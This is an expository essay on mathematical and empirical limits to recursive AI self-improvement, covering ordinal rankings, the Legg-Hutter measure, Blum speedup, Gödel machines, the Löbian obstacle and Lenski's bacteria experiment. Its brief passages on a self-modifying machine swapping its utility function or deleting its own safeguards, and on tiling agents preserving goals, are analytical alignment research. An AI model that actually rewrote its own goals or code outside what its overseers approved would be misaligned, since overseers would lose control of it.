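Suppose machine A knows the code of machine B and knows that everything B knows is true. A can then write a program that runs B and prints every ordinal program B recognises. A knows that everything this program prints is an ordinal program, and therefore that the program itself is one too. By definition, the program stands for an ordinal larger than all of B's, so A outranks B. For example, if B recognises the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, B's rank is ω, but A knows a program for ω and ranks at least ω +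 1.

No sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so there can be no endless chain of machines in which each knows the next one's code and knows that the next one is truthful. The statement of this second result doesn't involve Alexander's measure of intelligence, and he offers it to readers who reject that measure.

Alexander thinks designers would normally have both kinds of knowledge. A machine that designs another presumably knows the new machine's code, and it would want a highly intelligent successor to hold no false mathematical beliefs. He cites a remark by Kurt Gödel that a creator necessarily knows all the properties of its creatures. On these assumptions, no machine could design a more intelligent one. Alexander himself concludes only that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable.

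The machines in the proof are highly idealised. They are cut off from the world, know every logical consequence of what they know, hold no false beliefs, and have forever to list what they know. Time therefore plays no part in their ranking. Programmers who write a chess program know its code but still lose to it, because they can't carry out its calculations during a game. With unlimited time, they could run the program by hand and play just as well. If a successor needed only an hour for work that would take its designer a thousand years, that speed would not raise its rank.

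A successor can also learn things after its designer has finished. Alexander answers that at any moment the successor will have made only finitely many observations, so one could tell the designer what they were and compare the two again. The theorem then applies, but to a designer that knows more than it did when it designed the successor. Whether the successor has surpassed the original designer remains open.

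The result about chains is also limited, because it excludes only endless chains, and a hundred steps would be enough for Chalmers's argument. A machine of rank ω can begin a descending chain of any finite length. For example, the next machine can have rank one million, which leaves room for a million more after it. Someone who rejects Alexander's measure but accepts his second result can therefore still believe in as many generations as an explosion requires.

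Alexander describes how two machines could avoid this limit by each writing part of a third and keeping that part secret from the other, so that neither knew the whole code. He compares this to the Knight-Darwin law, a biological principle that no infinite chain of organisms can arise through asexual reproduction alone.

An easier way to avoid the theorem is to give up knowing that the successor is truthful, as most practical methods do. Developers who train a neural network know the training program and every number in the finished network, but they don't know that everything the network outputs is true, and language models plainly output some falsehoods. The same goes for artificial evolution, and for coding agents that keep whichever version of themselves scores best on a set of tests. All these methods accept a successor based on its results. The theorem applies to a designer that insists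 on knowing that its successor's mathematics is entirely sound, so it doesn't apply to them.

Chalmers's arithmetic depends on the assumption that gains of a fixed size will eventually cover any distance. This is true of ordinary numbers but not of Alexander's ordinals, where a series can gain 1 at every step forever and stay below ω. Alexander imagines a master machine that spends eternity designing machines, each significantly more intelligent than the last, while deliberately keeping all of them less intelligent than itself. If intelligence is measured with ordinary numbers and "significantly" means by at least a fixed amount, this is impossible, but only because of how ordinary numbers work.

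### A measure with a maximum

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published the best-known formal measure of machine intelligence in 2007. It scores an agent by the rewards it can earn across every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

Here π is the agent, and E is the set of computable environments whose total reward always lies between 0 and 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in the environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Simpler environments get more weight. One with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1.

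AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined some years earlier, has the highest possible score by construction, because it always chooses the action with the highest expected reward over this same weighted collection of environments. On this definition of intelligence, then, AIXI cannot be surpassed.

No program can compute AIXI's choices, so nobody could build it, but real machines can approach its score. For any number of steps T, a finite table could list what AIXI would do in every situation that could arise in its first T steps. Because the table is finite, some computer program contains it, even though nobody has a general method for filling it in. As T grows, the table's score rises towards AIXI's. There is therefore an endless series of better programs, with scores that approach a ceiling.

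Gains of a fixed size δ can't continue forever on such a scale. If δ is 0.01, at most 100 are possible. This limit is weaker evidence against the induction premise than it seems, because much of it comes from how the scale compresses achievements. A machine that learned to master one more environment with a 100-bit program would add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to its score, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, even if people found the achievement impressive. One could stretch the scale so that AIXI's score became infinite and machines' scores could rise forever, but no agent would rank above AIXI. The existence of a best agent is therefore the more solid part of the result.

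The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments, and changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents. The measure does not show whether the ceiling is just above the human level or far beyond it.

### The complexity of strong predictors

In 2006, Legg proved two theorems about prediction. A predictor here is a program that reads a sequence of zeros and ones and guesses each next digit. It learns the sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake. Let us call a predictor n-strong if it learns every sequence that a program of n bits or fewer can generate.

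The first theorem is that an n-strong predictor can't have a complexity much below n bits. For any predictor, one can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each prediction, so the predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong. This program is only a few lines longer than the predictor, so a simple predictor always fails on some fairly simple sequence. Legg also showed that n-strong predictors exist for every n, with a complexity only slightly above n bits.

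For any prediction program, then, a stronger one exists. The induction premise also requires that machines can find the stronger program, and here Legg's second theorem is discouraging. It shows that in any sound formal system of mathematics, there is some value of n beyond which no predictor can be proved n-strong, even if it is.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that such proofs existed for arbitrarily high n. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one that some predictor is a-million-strong, and then behave like that predictor. This program would have to contain only the number one million, which takes 20 bits, and a search routine of fixed length. For high enough n, such a program would be far too simple to have the strength proved for it, which contradicts the first theorem.

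A machine that adopts a stronger predictor only after proving its strength must therefore eventually stop, unless it can justify new axioms. A machine that relies on tests doesn't have to stop at that point, but it can't confirm by testing that a predictor will learn all the infinitely long sequences in question.

Counting bits also shows a limit on how fast an isolated chain of machines can improve. If each machine is a deterministic program that receives nothing from outside, the first machine and the number n fully determine the nth machine. Its complexity can exceed that of the first machine by at most a fixed constant plus the number of bits needed to write down n, which is between 20 and 30 for the millionth machine. Matt Mahoney published a logarithmic limit of this kind in 2010. Together with Legg's first theorem, it means that the strength of predictors in such a chain can rise only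 logarithmically. The chain cannot keep gaining even one bit of strength in every generation, so on this measure the induction premise, taken for every n, is false for isolated machines.

This result is limited in two ways. First, machines need not be isolated, and one that observes the world or runs experiments keeps taking in new information. Second, complexity in this sense has little to do with what a machine can do in a limited time. A program that starts with only the rules of chess can become far better by playing against itself, yet its complexity hardly increases, because rerunning the short original program would recreate the expert player. Yampolskiy writes that the fundamental open problem of the field is whether a system can intentionally invent a "more capable and so a more complex system". Legg proved that greater capability requires greater complexity for predictors that must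 eventually stop making mistakes on every simple sequence, but this is not true of skill at chess.

### Functions with no fastest program

Manuel Blum's speedup theorem, published in 1967, shows that some computable functions have no fastest program. For any computable degree of speedup, however extreme, there is a function for which every program can be beaten by at least that margin on all but finitely many inputs. If the margin is exponential, then on any of those inputs where the old program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, the new one takes at most 1,000. The theorem applies to the new program as well, so there is an endless series of programs for the same function, each faster than the last by at least the chosen margin.

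Blum's construction goes through a numbered list of all programs and makes the function differ from any program that runs too fast. Computing the function this way requires simulating the programs on the list, and those near the beginning take the most time. A faster program skips the first k of them by storing a finite table of which ones the construction eliminates, and at what point. A larger table lets it skip more programs and run faster still.

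The difficulty is getting the tables. In 1971 Blum proved that, if the required speedup is large enough, no general procedure can take any program for such a function and return one that is faster on all but finitely many inputs. He also proved that, for a large class of functions, a procedure can take any program and find one that is faster on infinitely many inputs, though perhaps not on the rest.

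So a better program can always exist even when no machine has a reliable way to find it. Blum's first theorem can't support the induction premise without a way to find that program. His second theorem doesn't refute the premise either, because programmers speed up particular programs every day without a procedure that works for all of them.

The functions in the theorem are also artificial. For many ordinary tasks, people know a method that is close to the best possible. For instance, sorting n items by comparing pairs takes at least on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case, and familiar methods come close to the minimum. Even for Blum's functions, the running time on any one input can fall only finitely many times, because running times are whole numbers. Later programs in the series show their advantage on larger and larger inputs, which may soon be too large for anyone to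 use.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a supercompiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster and can be applied to its own code. He suggests that the first application might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and that after a few more it would stop improving. The numbers are illustrative, but the reason for the stall is general. Rewriting its own code makes the supercompiler faster at applying the same rules but adds no new ones.

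### Programs that contain their own description

The newest formal work concerns the properties a machine needs to rewrite itself completely. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that machines below some critical complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones, in a process that may become "explosive". *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, preprint, July 2026) proposes a similar threshold for self-improving AI, called the introspection threshold. Introspection here means a program's ability to simulate its own operation.

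They start from Stephen Kleene's theorem that a program can obtain and use its own source code. They use it to construct a program that reads its own code, simulates that code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result, and outputs a modified version of itself, which then runs in its place and repeats the process. The introspection threshold is their conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with a structure like this one.

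Zhang and colleagues present a completeness theorem, which states that such a program can reach every possible source code in finitely many rewrites. This can't be true of every individual program, because each program in their framework has one successor, determined by its own modification rule, and a program whose rule is to change nothing will stay the same forever. Their proof instead chooses the rules to suit the target code. It uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a rule that goes through all possible texts in order, then switches to a rule that installs the target code. The proof supports the weaker claim that no part of the code is permanently protected from change.

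Reaching a program in this way has nothing to do with improvement. Before reaching a given 1,000-bit text, the program would have to go through every shorter text, and there are about 10³⁰¹ of those. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't guarantee rising performance, which depends on how the program evaluates and modifies itself.

A second theorem states that a system capable of complete self-modification must contain a full description of itself and the means to interpret it. The theorem assumes that nobody supplies the system with its own code and that the system works out every change itself. It also requires that the system be able to write anything anywhere in its own code, which is far more than improvement needs. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system which receives its code from outside escapes the theorem, though they think it then stays dependent on outside help.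 An agent that reads its own program from a disk is one such system.

The dependence matters for whether a machine can improve entirely alone, but it matters less for the induction premise. Designers don't need a complete description of themselves to build a better successor, and people have been improving AI for decades without one.

Zhang and colleagues judge that no one has shown that today's language models cross the threshold. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are far too large for the model to read at once, and they find no established evidence that models in use can inspect and control their own weights. Even if this is correct, it is an obstacle to one kind of self-improvement, in which a model works directly on itself without help from surrounding software or people.

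Their third theorem, the most relevant to finding improvements, states that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it performs above a given level. This follows from Rice's theorem, which implies the same for any property of what programs compute, unless all programs have the property or none do. As with Blum's 1971 result, a machine can still evaluate some programs correctly, and it can test others for a limited time. The program in the preprint runs such limited tests, so it risks adopting a change that does well in the test and badly later. A stricter version would accept only changes it had proved beneficial, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this version is equivalent to an earlier design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

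## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after a proof

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. It looks like a promising candidate for a method that works at every level, since it can improve even the part of itself that looks for improvements. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) sets out the design and proves what he calls a global optimality theorem. The theorem concerns the quality of any rewrites the machine makes, but does not establish that it will make any.

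### How the machine works

The machine has a single life made up of discrete time steps. It receives inputs from its environment, including rewards, and sends outputs that may affect later inputs. Its usual goal at any time t is to maximise the expected total reward over the rest of its life,

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)],

where r(t) is the reward at step t and T is the last step.

The initial software has two parts that run side by side. One deals with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs from axioms the designers supply. These axioms describe how each instruction changes the state of the hardware, what brings rewards or penalties, and what the designers know about the environment, which may be only a range of possible probability distributions. They also cover arithmetic, probability theory, the utility function u, and the initial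 software itself, including the proof searcher. Including a description of the software within itself isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own code.

A rewrite then happens in four steps:

1. The searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording something they read in the machine's memory, so no invalid step can get in.
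2. A proof technique also writes a candidate program, called *switchprog*, that would change the machine's software.
3. The technique asks the machine to check whether the last line of the proof is a "target theorem". This is a statement that, at a given time t₁, running *switchprog* has higher expected utility than keeping the present software, which would go on searching.
4. If it is, and there is still time before t₁, the machine hands control to *switchprog*, which may rewrite everything, including the proof searcher.

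Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Gödel machine sorts parcels and earns one unit of reward for each. It takes 10 seconds per parcel and has 1,000,000 seconds left, so with its present software it will sort 100,000. The searcher then finds a routine that takes 8 seconds per parcel. Installing it takes 1,000 seconds, during which the machine does nothing else. If the machine installed this routine and never changed again, it would sort 124,875 parcels, a gain of 24,875.

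The target theorem requires a more demanding comparison, because a machine that declines the rewrite keeps searching. Suppose another 100,000 seconds of searching would turn up a routine that takes 5 seconds, with the same installation time. If the machine waited for that routine, it would sort 189,800 parcels, so installing the 8-second routine and deleting the searcher would be a mistake. But if the rewrite keeps the searcher, the machine can install the 8-second routine now and the 5-second one later, and sort 192,100 parcels. This is 2,300 more than it would sort by waiting, so the target theorem is true. The machine would not know these totals in advance, but it only has to prove which option has the higher expected utility.

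The time installation takes matters more near the end of the machine's life. With 4,000 seconds left and no better routine to find, the old routine would sort 400 parcels and the new one 375, so the machine should keep the old routine.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

The global optimality theorem applies if designers can state the utility function formally and the axioms are consistent. Under these conditions, if the machine rewrites itself by running a program for which it has proved a target theorem, starting that program has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative later.

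The proof takes only a few lines. The alternative to switching is to keep searching, and the value of continuing already includes the value of any better program the search might find. If waiting for such a program were better, the machine could not have proved that switching now was better.

The axioms have to be true as well as consistent. An axiom that misstates the speed of the machine's memory could be consistent with the others and still let the machine prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

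The theorem therefore guarantees that each rewrite is an improvement according to the machine's own axioms and utility function. The guarantee covers long-term effects, since the expected utility of a rewrite accounts for all the later rewrites it leads to. The machine also can't swap its utility function for one that gives easy rewards, unless it can prove that the swap is useful according to the present function.

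The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. If the machine searches for its entire lifetime without proving a target theorem, it never rewrites itself, and the theorem still holds. The theorem also sets no minimum gain, so it has no counterpart to Chalmers's fixed δ. In the example, an advantage of one parcel would have justified the rewrite as well as 2,300 did. Schmidhuber describes a relaxed version in which the machine accepts any rewrite that it can prove will not make things worse, so the gain can be zero. One rewrite also need not lead to another.

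The gains are in utility, which can increase even as intelligence falls. Schmidhuber describes a task in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one action forever, as quickly as possible. A Gödel machine might then delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher. This rewrite would be globally optimal by the theorem, but it would leave the machine less intelligent and unable to rewrite itself again.

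Schmidhuber also proves that if some proof technique can produce the required proof in f steps, the searcher needs at most a constant multiple of f steps. Theorists often ignore such constants, but this one can be enormous, because each extra bit in a technique halves the share of time the searcher gives it. For a technique 100 bits long, the constant is about 2¹⁰⁰. If that technique takes 1,000 steps, the searcher may need around 10³³, which would take about 40 million years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second.

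Schmidhuber answers that a Gödel machine can find and install improvements to its own searcher, unlike some of Hutter's earlier designs, whose searchers were fixed. The searcher can also spend half its time on techniques that build on the last successful one. Early gains could then speed up later ones, as recursive self-improvement requires. But the machine has to find the first improvement with the slow searcher, unless its designers give it a head start by adding useful theorems as axioms. Schmidhuber leaves open which theorems to add.

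### Useful changes without proofs

Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Some of these statements may be target theorems, so even a Gödel machine with unlimited time has to ignore some improvements, as Schmidhuber accepts. One can construct environments in which the machine never proves a target theorem. A machine with limited time must also ignore any improvement whose proof takes too long to find.

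Proof-based search is guaranteed to find a superior program only if that program's superiority follows from the axioms. Yampolskiy makes the broader claim that the search is guaranteed to find a superior program if one exists, although he says it isn't feasible in practice.

Schmidhuber thinks these restrictions should not worry anyone, because if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people can't do much either. This seems wrong, since people constantly adopt changes they can't prove useful. Engineers find out whether a larger neural network is better by training and testing it, and nobody knows how to derive the result from axioms.

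His partial answer is that a proof can be about probabilities. The machine can record its observations as theorems and combine them with probability theory to prove that a change has a higher expected utility given past results. Much of what people learn by testing could enter a proof this way. But the proof also needs a prior distribution, an assumption about how likely each possible environment was before any observations. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes this point about all agents that rely on logical proof. If the prior is badly wrong, a valid proof can lead the machine to make a bad rewrite.

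Finding good axioms about the environment is especially hard for a machine that is part of it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that such an agent's models have to fit inside the world they describe, so the agent can't model every detail, although traditional theories of rational action allow for this. A Gödel machine in a small simulated world could have complete and accurate axioms, but one in an office or a laboratory would have to work with approximations.

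### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A further difficulty arises when a machine has to rely on proofs that haven't been found yet. In the parcel example, the case for switching depended partly on rewrites that the searcher would find later. The natural general argument is that the new program will change itself only when it proves a change useful, and whatever it proves is true, so its changes will be useful. But the machine may be unable to prove that whatever the new program proves is true.

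The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If T proves the statement "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. Suppose T could prove that statement for every P. Then it could prove it for 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 0 = 1. So if T is consistent, a machine that reasons in T can't prove that everything a successor proves in T will be true.

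*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls this the Löbian obstacle. It studies "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Each agent has to prove that creating its successor will achieve a fixed goal; it doesn't maximise utility. Some of the work was done at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) calls for caution in developing AI systems that can exceed human general intelligence. A proof that such a system's successors would keep its goals would be very valuable.

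The simplest way round the obstacle is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A machine that uses T₁₀₀ can prove that everything a successor proves in T₉₉ is true. That successor can do the same for one that uses T₉₈, and so on. After 100 generations, the latest machine uses T₀ and can't prove this about a successor with the same axioms.

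As with Alexander's chains of machines, this rules out only an endless sequence. Designers who wanted 463 generations, enough for a hundredfold increase at 1% each, could start with T₄₆₃ if they were willing to trust it. Weaker axioms also do not necessarily make a machine less capable in practice. Ordinary arithmetic is enough for many proofs about programs, so the last machine could be a far better engineer than the first. It would rank lower only on a measure of purely mathematical knowledge, such as Alexander's ordinals.

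It is unclear how much the obstacle restricts the Gödel machine itself. The target theorem compares two futures, and some comparisons don't require trust in later proofs. For example, to justify a rewrite that ends the search, the machine only has to prove that nothing it might find later would be worth the wait. But a rewrite that is valuable mainly because it leads to further rewrites needs an argument that those later rewrites will be good, and Löb's theorem blocks the most natural one.

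### Repairs and what they cost

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical workarounds for the obstacle in simple settings. One workaround uses axioms that refer to an unspecified whole number. When a successor proves something about that number, its designer may accept the slightly weaker claim that the same thing holds for the number one smaller. Because the number is never specified, every generation can use the same axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered the problem only partly solved, and they had no satisfactory rule for how a self-modifying agent should make decisions when it is uncertain about its environment.

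Benja Fallenstein, who also worked with MIRI, showed in 2013 that there is an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next consistent. The supply of weaker axioms therefore need not run out. But a designer wants more than a proof of consistency, because a consistent successor can still prove false statements.

Fallenstein and Nate Soares found in 2014 that, in a model based on formal logic, straightforward designs fail in one of two ways. Some can't approve even obviously safe rewrites, because of the Löbian obstacle. Others trust their successors too readily and may put off an important task forever, which is known as the procrastination paradox. For example, a machine that has to press a button once, at any time, can leave the job to a trusted successor, which can leave it to another, and so on, so that none of them ever presses it.

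Yampolskiy applies the paradox to self-improvement. A machine might postpone a change indefinitely if making it later would be just as good. The relaxed version of Schmidhuber's theorem avoids this problem, because the machine makes the change as soon as it has proved that switching is at least as good as waiting. In most tasks, waiting also reduces the reward, as it does for the parcel sorter.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) replaces truth with assertibility, which roughly means being entitled to assert a statement. This allows one machine to accept another's judgement that a particular action is permissible. It is harder for a machine to approve in advance every judgement its successor might make. The paper solves this by letting the successor think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which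 parts of its code it may rewrite. The parts it may not rewrite would never improve, and they might eventually limit the rest.

The problem also arises outside work on self-improvement. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referential sentences. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are based on one of these logics. The paper proposes two consistent replacements. Any consistent replacement must drop at least one of the usual assumptions about knowledge or belief, because together they produce the contradiction.

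Another approach is to accept probabilities instead of proof. In 2016, Garrabrant and several colleagues described logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that leads a reasoner to trust its own future beliefs. This trust is guaranteed only in the long run, and the method is far too slow for practical use.

These repairs might allow a machine to approve a better successor, but they don't help it find one. Even a complete solution to the Löbian obstacle therefore wouldn't determine how many gains the machine makes or how large they are.

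### From the theory to a working machine

In the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's paper, Schmidhuber argued, according to Chalmers, that AI research was close to its goal and that Gödel machines were well on the path to self-improving intelligence that would lead to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers wrote that he lacked the expertise to assess the argument fully, but advised some caution about researchers' bold claims for their own frameworks. He hesitated because the implementation of Gödel machines lagged far behind the theory, and he asked for evidence that an implementation capable of producing an explosion would be practically possible within, say, the next century.

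His doubt still looks justified. Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on the technical problems of building a Gödel machine around that time, but no full implementation seems to have appeared by October 2026. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively. He also reports Nivel and Thórisson's view that self-programming has to proceed by experiment because proofs of correctness are intractable.

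Recent systems with similar names don't require proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, present coding agents that edit their own code, and describe their method as an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine. It estimates which versions will lead to further improvements, while the related Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes on programming tasks. Other current methods don't wait for proofs either. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) reports that language models routinely revise their own outputs, train on data they generated and rewrite the software around them.

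*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* attributes the success of AI up to 2014 to a shift from systems based on logic to systems based on statistical learning. It is hard to prove much about what a statistical learning system will do, so designers who insist on proofs cannot use most of the methods that have worked best.

Automated theorem proving has improved greatly since Schmidhuber described his design, which weakens one practical objection to it. Better provers could find target theorems sooner, perhaps soon enough to be useful for small programs in well-understood environments. But they would not supply accurate axioms about a complicated environment. Even a working Gödel machine wouldn't establish the induction premise, because the optimality theorem applies equally to a machine that makes one tiny rewrite and then stops.

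## Evolution in bacteria and in computers

Evolution keeps useful changes without proving anything about them, and it has produced human intelligence. Chalmers takes this as evidence that people can build AI, because designers with intelligence and foresight should be able to produce intelligence much faster than evolution, which has neither. He also counts artificial evolution among his extendible methods. In a footnote, he suggests that evolution might be an indirect case of self-improvement, since less intelligent organisms give rise to more intelligent ones through reproduction, variation and selection. He sets this case aside because he means something more direct by "creation".

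Human evolution is a single, biased example of intelligence evolving. Anyone who can ask how intelligence arose must live on a planet where it did, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion. The history of life doesn't show a general trend towards intelligence. Bacteria have been evolving for more than three billion years, and most of their descendants are still bacteria.

### What selection guarantees

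Suppose half of a population leaves two offspring each and the other half leaves three, and offspring are exactly like their parents. The average is 2.5. In the next generation, 60% of the population leaves three offspring each, so the average rises to 2.6.

The same thing happens whenever each type has a fixed reproductive rate. If the average rate is m and the variance is V, each type's share of the next generation is its present share times its rate, divided by m. The new average is m + V/m. In the example, V is 0.25, so the gain is 0.25/2.5, or 0.1. Since V can't be negative, selection alone never lowers the average.

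This is a real guarantee, but V shrinks as the faster type takes over, and the average in the example never passes 3. Raising it further requires a mutant that reproduces even faster, and the arithmetic doesn't ensure that one will appear. The guarantee also requires the rates to stay fixed. If a strain spreads by poisoning its neighbours, the average can fall.

Natural selection raises the rate of reproduction under present conditions. It raises intelligence only when more intelligent organisms leave more offspring despite the extra food a larger brain needs. In artificial evolution, designers can select for anything they can score, but selection then raises that score and not necessarily anything else.

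### Lenski's twelve populations

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment that shows how long such gains can last. He started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain. Each day, researchers move 0.1 ml of each culture into 9.9 ml of fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold, or 6.6 generations, on a small supply of glucose (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015, *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*). Every 500 generations they freeze samples, which stay alive.

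Researchers can therefore thaw the ancestors and make them compete with their descendants. They mix the two, let both grow, and count the colonies of each. A harmless genetic marker makes one kind's colonies red and the other's white. Relative fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates. If the descendants double 7.5 times while the ancestors double 5 times, the descendants' relative fitness is 1.5.

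The conditions hardly change from one year to the next, so one might expect the bacteria to run out of improvements. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski tested this by fitting two curves to the first 50,000 generations. With w for fitness and t for the number of generations, the best fits were:

- a hyperbola, w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)
- a power law, w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

As t grows, t/(t + 4431) approaches 1, so the hyperbola levels off at a fitness of about 1.70, while the power law keeps rising without limit.

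| Generation | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1 million | 1.70 | 2.25 |
| 1 billion | 1.70 | 4.34 |

Both curves fit the data well, but the power law fits better. When Wiser and his colleagues fitted the curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also came close to predicting the later gains, while the hyperbola underestimated them.

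Lenski and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations, leaving out three that the standard test can't measure reliably. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the hyperbola predicted a gain of 1.3% and the power law 3.9%. The bacteria gained 5.1%. Only the last 10,000 of these generations lay outside the data used for the original fit. Over those, the hyperbola predicted 0.5% and the power law 1.7%, and the bacteria gained 2.7%. The hyperbola's predictions are clearly too low, and if the power law is wrong, its predictions seem to be too low as well.

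The published test of the two curves stops at 60,000 generations, but later samples exist. Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* reports that the team froze the 80,000-generation populations on 7 August, with two of the twelve running slightly behind, and IFLScience gives the year as 2024. The team was "pretty sure" that fitness had reached a new high. From 60,000 to 80,000 generations, the power law predicts a gain of 2.8% and the hyperbola 0.7%, so measuring these samples would be a useful further test. The experiment continues at Michigan State University, where it returned after 7,000 generations in Texas, according to *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025).

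### Growth without limit and without a minimum gain

The power law is unbounded, but it doesn't satisfy the induction premise, because the gain per 10,000 generations eventually falls below any fixed δ. Under the power law, the first 10,000 generations add 0.46 to fitness, the next 10,000 add 0.10, and the 10,000 before the millionth generation add only 0.002. Reaching twice the ancestor's fitness takes about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years of daily transfers. Reaching ten times its fitness takes about 2.7 billion years.

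Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski derived a power law from two processes known to occur in the flasks. A beneficial mutation tends to help less when the bacterium carrying it is already fit. And because bacteria don't mix their genes by sexual reproduction, lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, and many of those mutations disappear.

Three of the nine populations that Lenski and colleagues tested also evolved mutation rates about a hundred times higher, and these three were fitter than the other six at every time point. This is the closest the experiment came to recursive self-improvement, because a genetic change sped up later gains. But the effect was modest, since a typical pair of the nine populations differed in fitness by only several per cent.

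Another population did worse than its rivals and also improved the least after generation 40,000, although with diminishing returns the least fit population should improve fastest. Lenski and colleagues infer that it was stuck in a region with fewer opportunities, much like the designer on a local peak in Chalmers's landscape.

The most striking change was that one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, an ingredient of the medium that neither the ancestor nor the other populations can use. Neither curve covers this change, because the standard competitions can't measure that population properly. The new ability supports Chalmers's point that a process can escape the limits of one method by finding another, but it evolved in only one of the twelve populations.

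### What a good fit leaves open

No fit to 60,000 generations of data can show that fitness has no limit. A curve that follows the power law up to a fitness of 3 and then goes flat would match all the data equally well, since the bacteria would need about 20 million generations, or more than 8,000 years, to reach that fitness. Fitness must also have a limit, because a cell can't grow and divide instantly. Lenski and colleagues cautiously conclude that adaptation can continue "indefinitely—or at least for a long time".

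The power law's advantage is also smaller than the original figures suggest. Wiser and his colleagues measured how well each curve matched the average of the populations, which hides much of the scatter. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, used the individual measurements instead and found that the power law explained 70.1% of the variation and the hyperbola 68.2%.

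They wrote the power law slightly differently, as w = 1 + (0.000007t)^0.3. At generation 50,000, their version gives a fitness of about 1.73 and the original gives about 1.70. At generation one billion, theirs gives about 15 and the original gives 4.3. Both versions are unbounded and fit the record, so we can't tell from the record how fast fitness would grow in the distant future.

Whether fitness levels off can depend on how one measures it, and the same is true of intelligence. Fink and Manhart simulated a population whose fitness stopped rising when measured per day of growth but kept rising when measured per generation. In Lenski's bacteria, the power law fits better on both measures.

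*The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowdown in fitness gains alone does little to show which of several explanations is right, including some in which mutations don't affect one another's benefits at all. The case for a power law is also not equally strong in other organisms. In *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness*, a power law was the most probable model for several sets of yeast data, but for at least one set, a model with a fitness ceiling was almost as probable.

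Bacteria can start making large fitness gains again when they move to a new environment. *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* reports that 1,000 generations on a medium short of nitrogen raised fitness by 56%, whereas 1,000 generations on the medium used in Lenski's experiment made no significant difference. Lenski's populations had needed at least 20,000 generations for a similar gain. But each of these gains is in fitness for a particular environment, and a series of them in different environments need not produce a bacterium that is better in general.

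### Tierra and Avida

Evolution is much faster in a computer, and researchers can choose the environment. The ecologist Thomas Ray built one of the first such systems, Tierra, around 1990. He placed an 80-instruction program in a simulated computer's memory, where it only copied itself. The system introduced random errors and deleted old or faulty programs when memory filled up, so programs that copied themselves faster became more common.

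Parasites soon appeared, programs of about 45 instructions that had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's code instead. Some hosts evolved resistance, and other programs began to exploit the parasites. Ray had written none of these strategies. He also found a program that could copy itself with only 22 instructions. Shorter programs have an advantage in Tierra because they take less time to copy.

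Selection in Tierra can therefore make organisms simpler. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* estimates the complexity of 26 Tierran organisms, where complexity is roughly how much of an organism's program affects what it does. Ray's original program scores about 70, and none of the others scores higher. The nine that appeared last score between 26 and 44.

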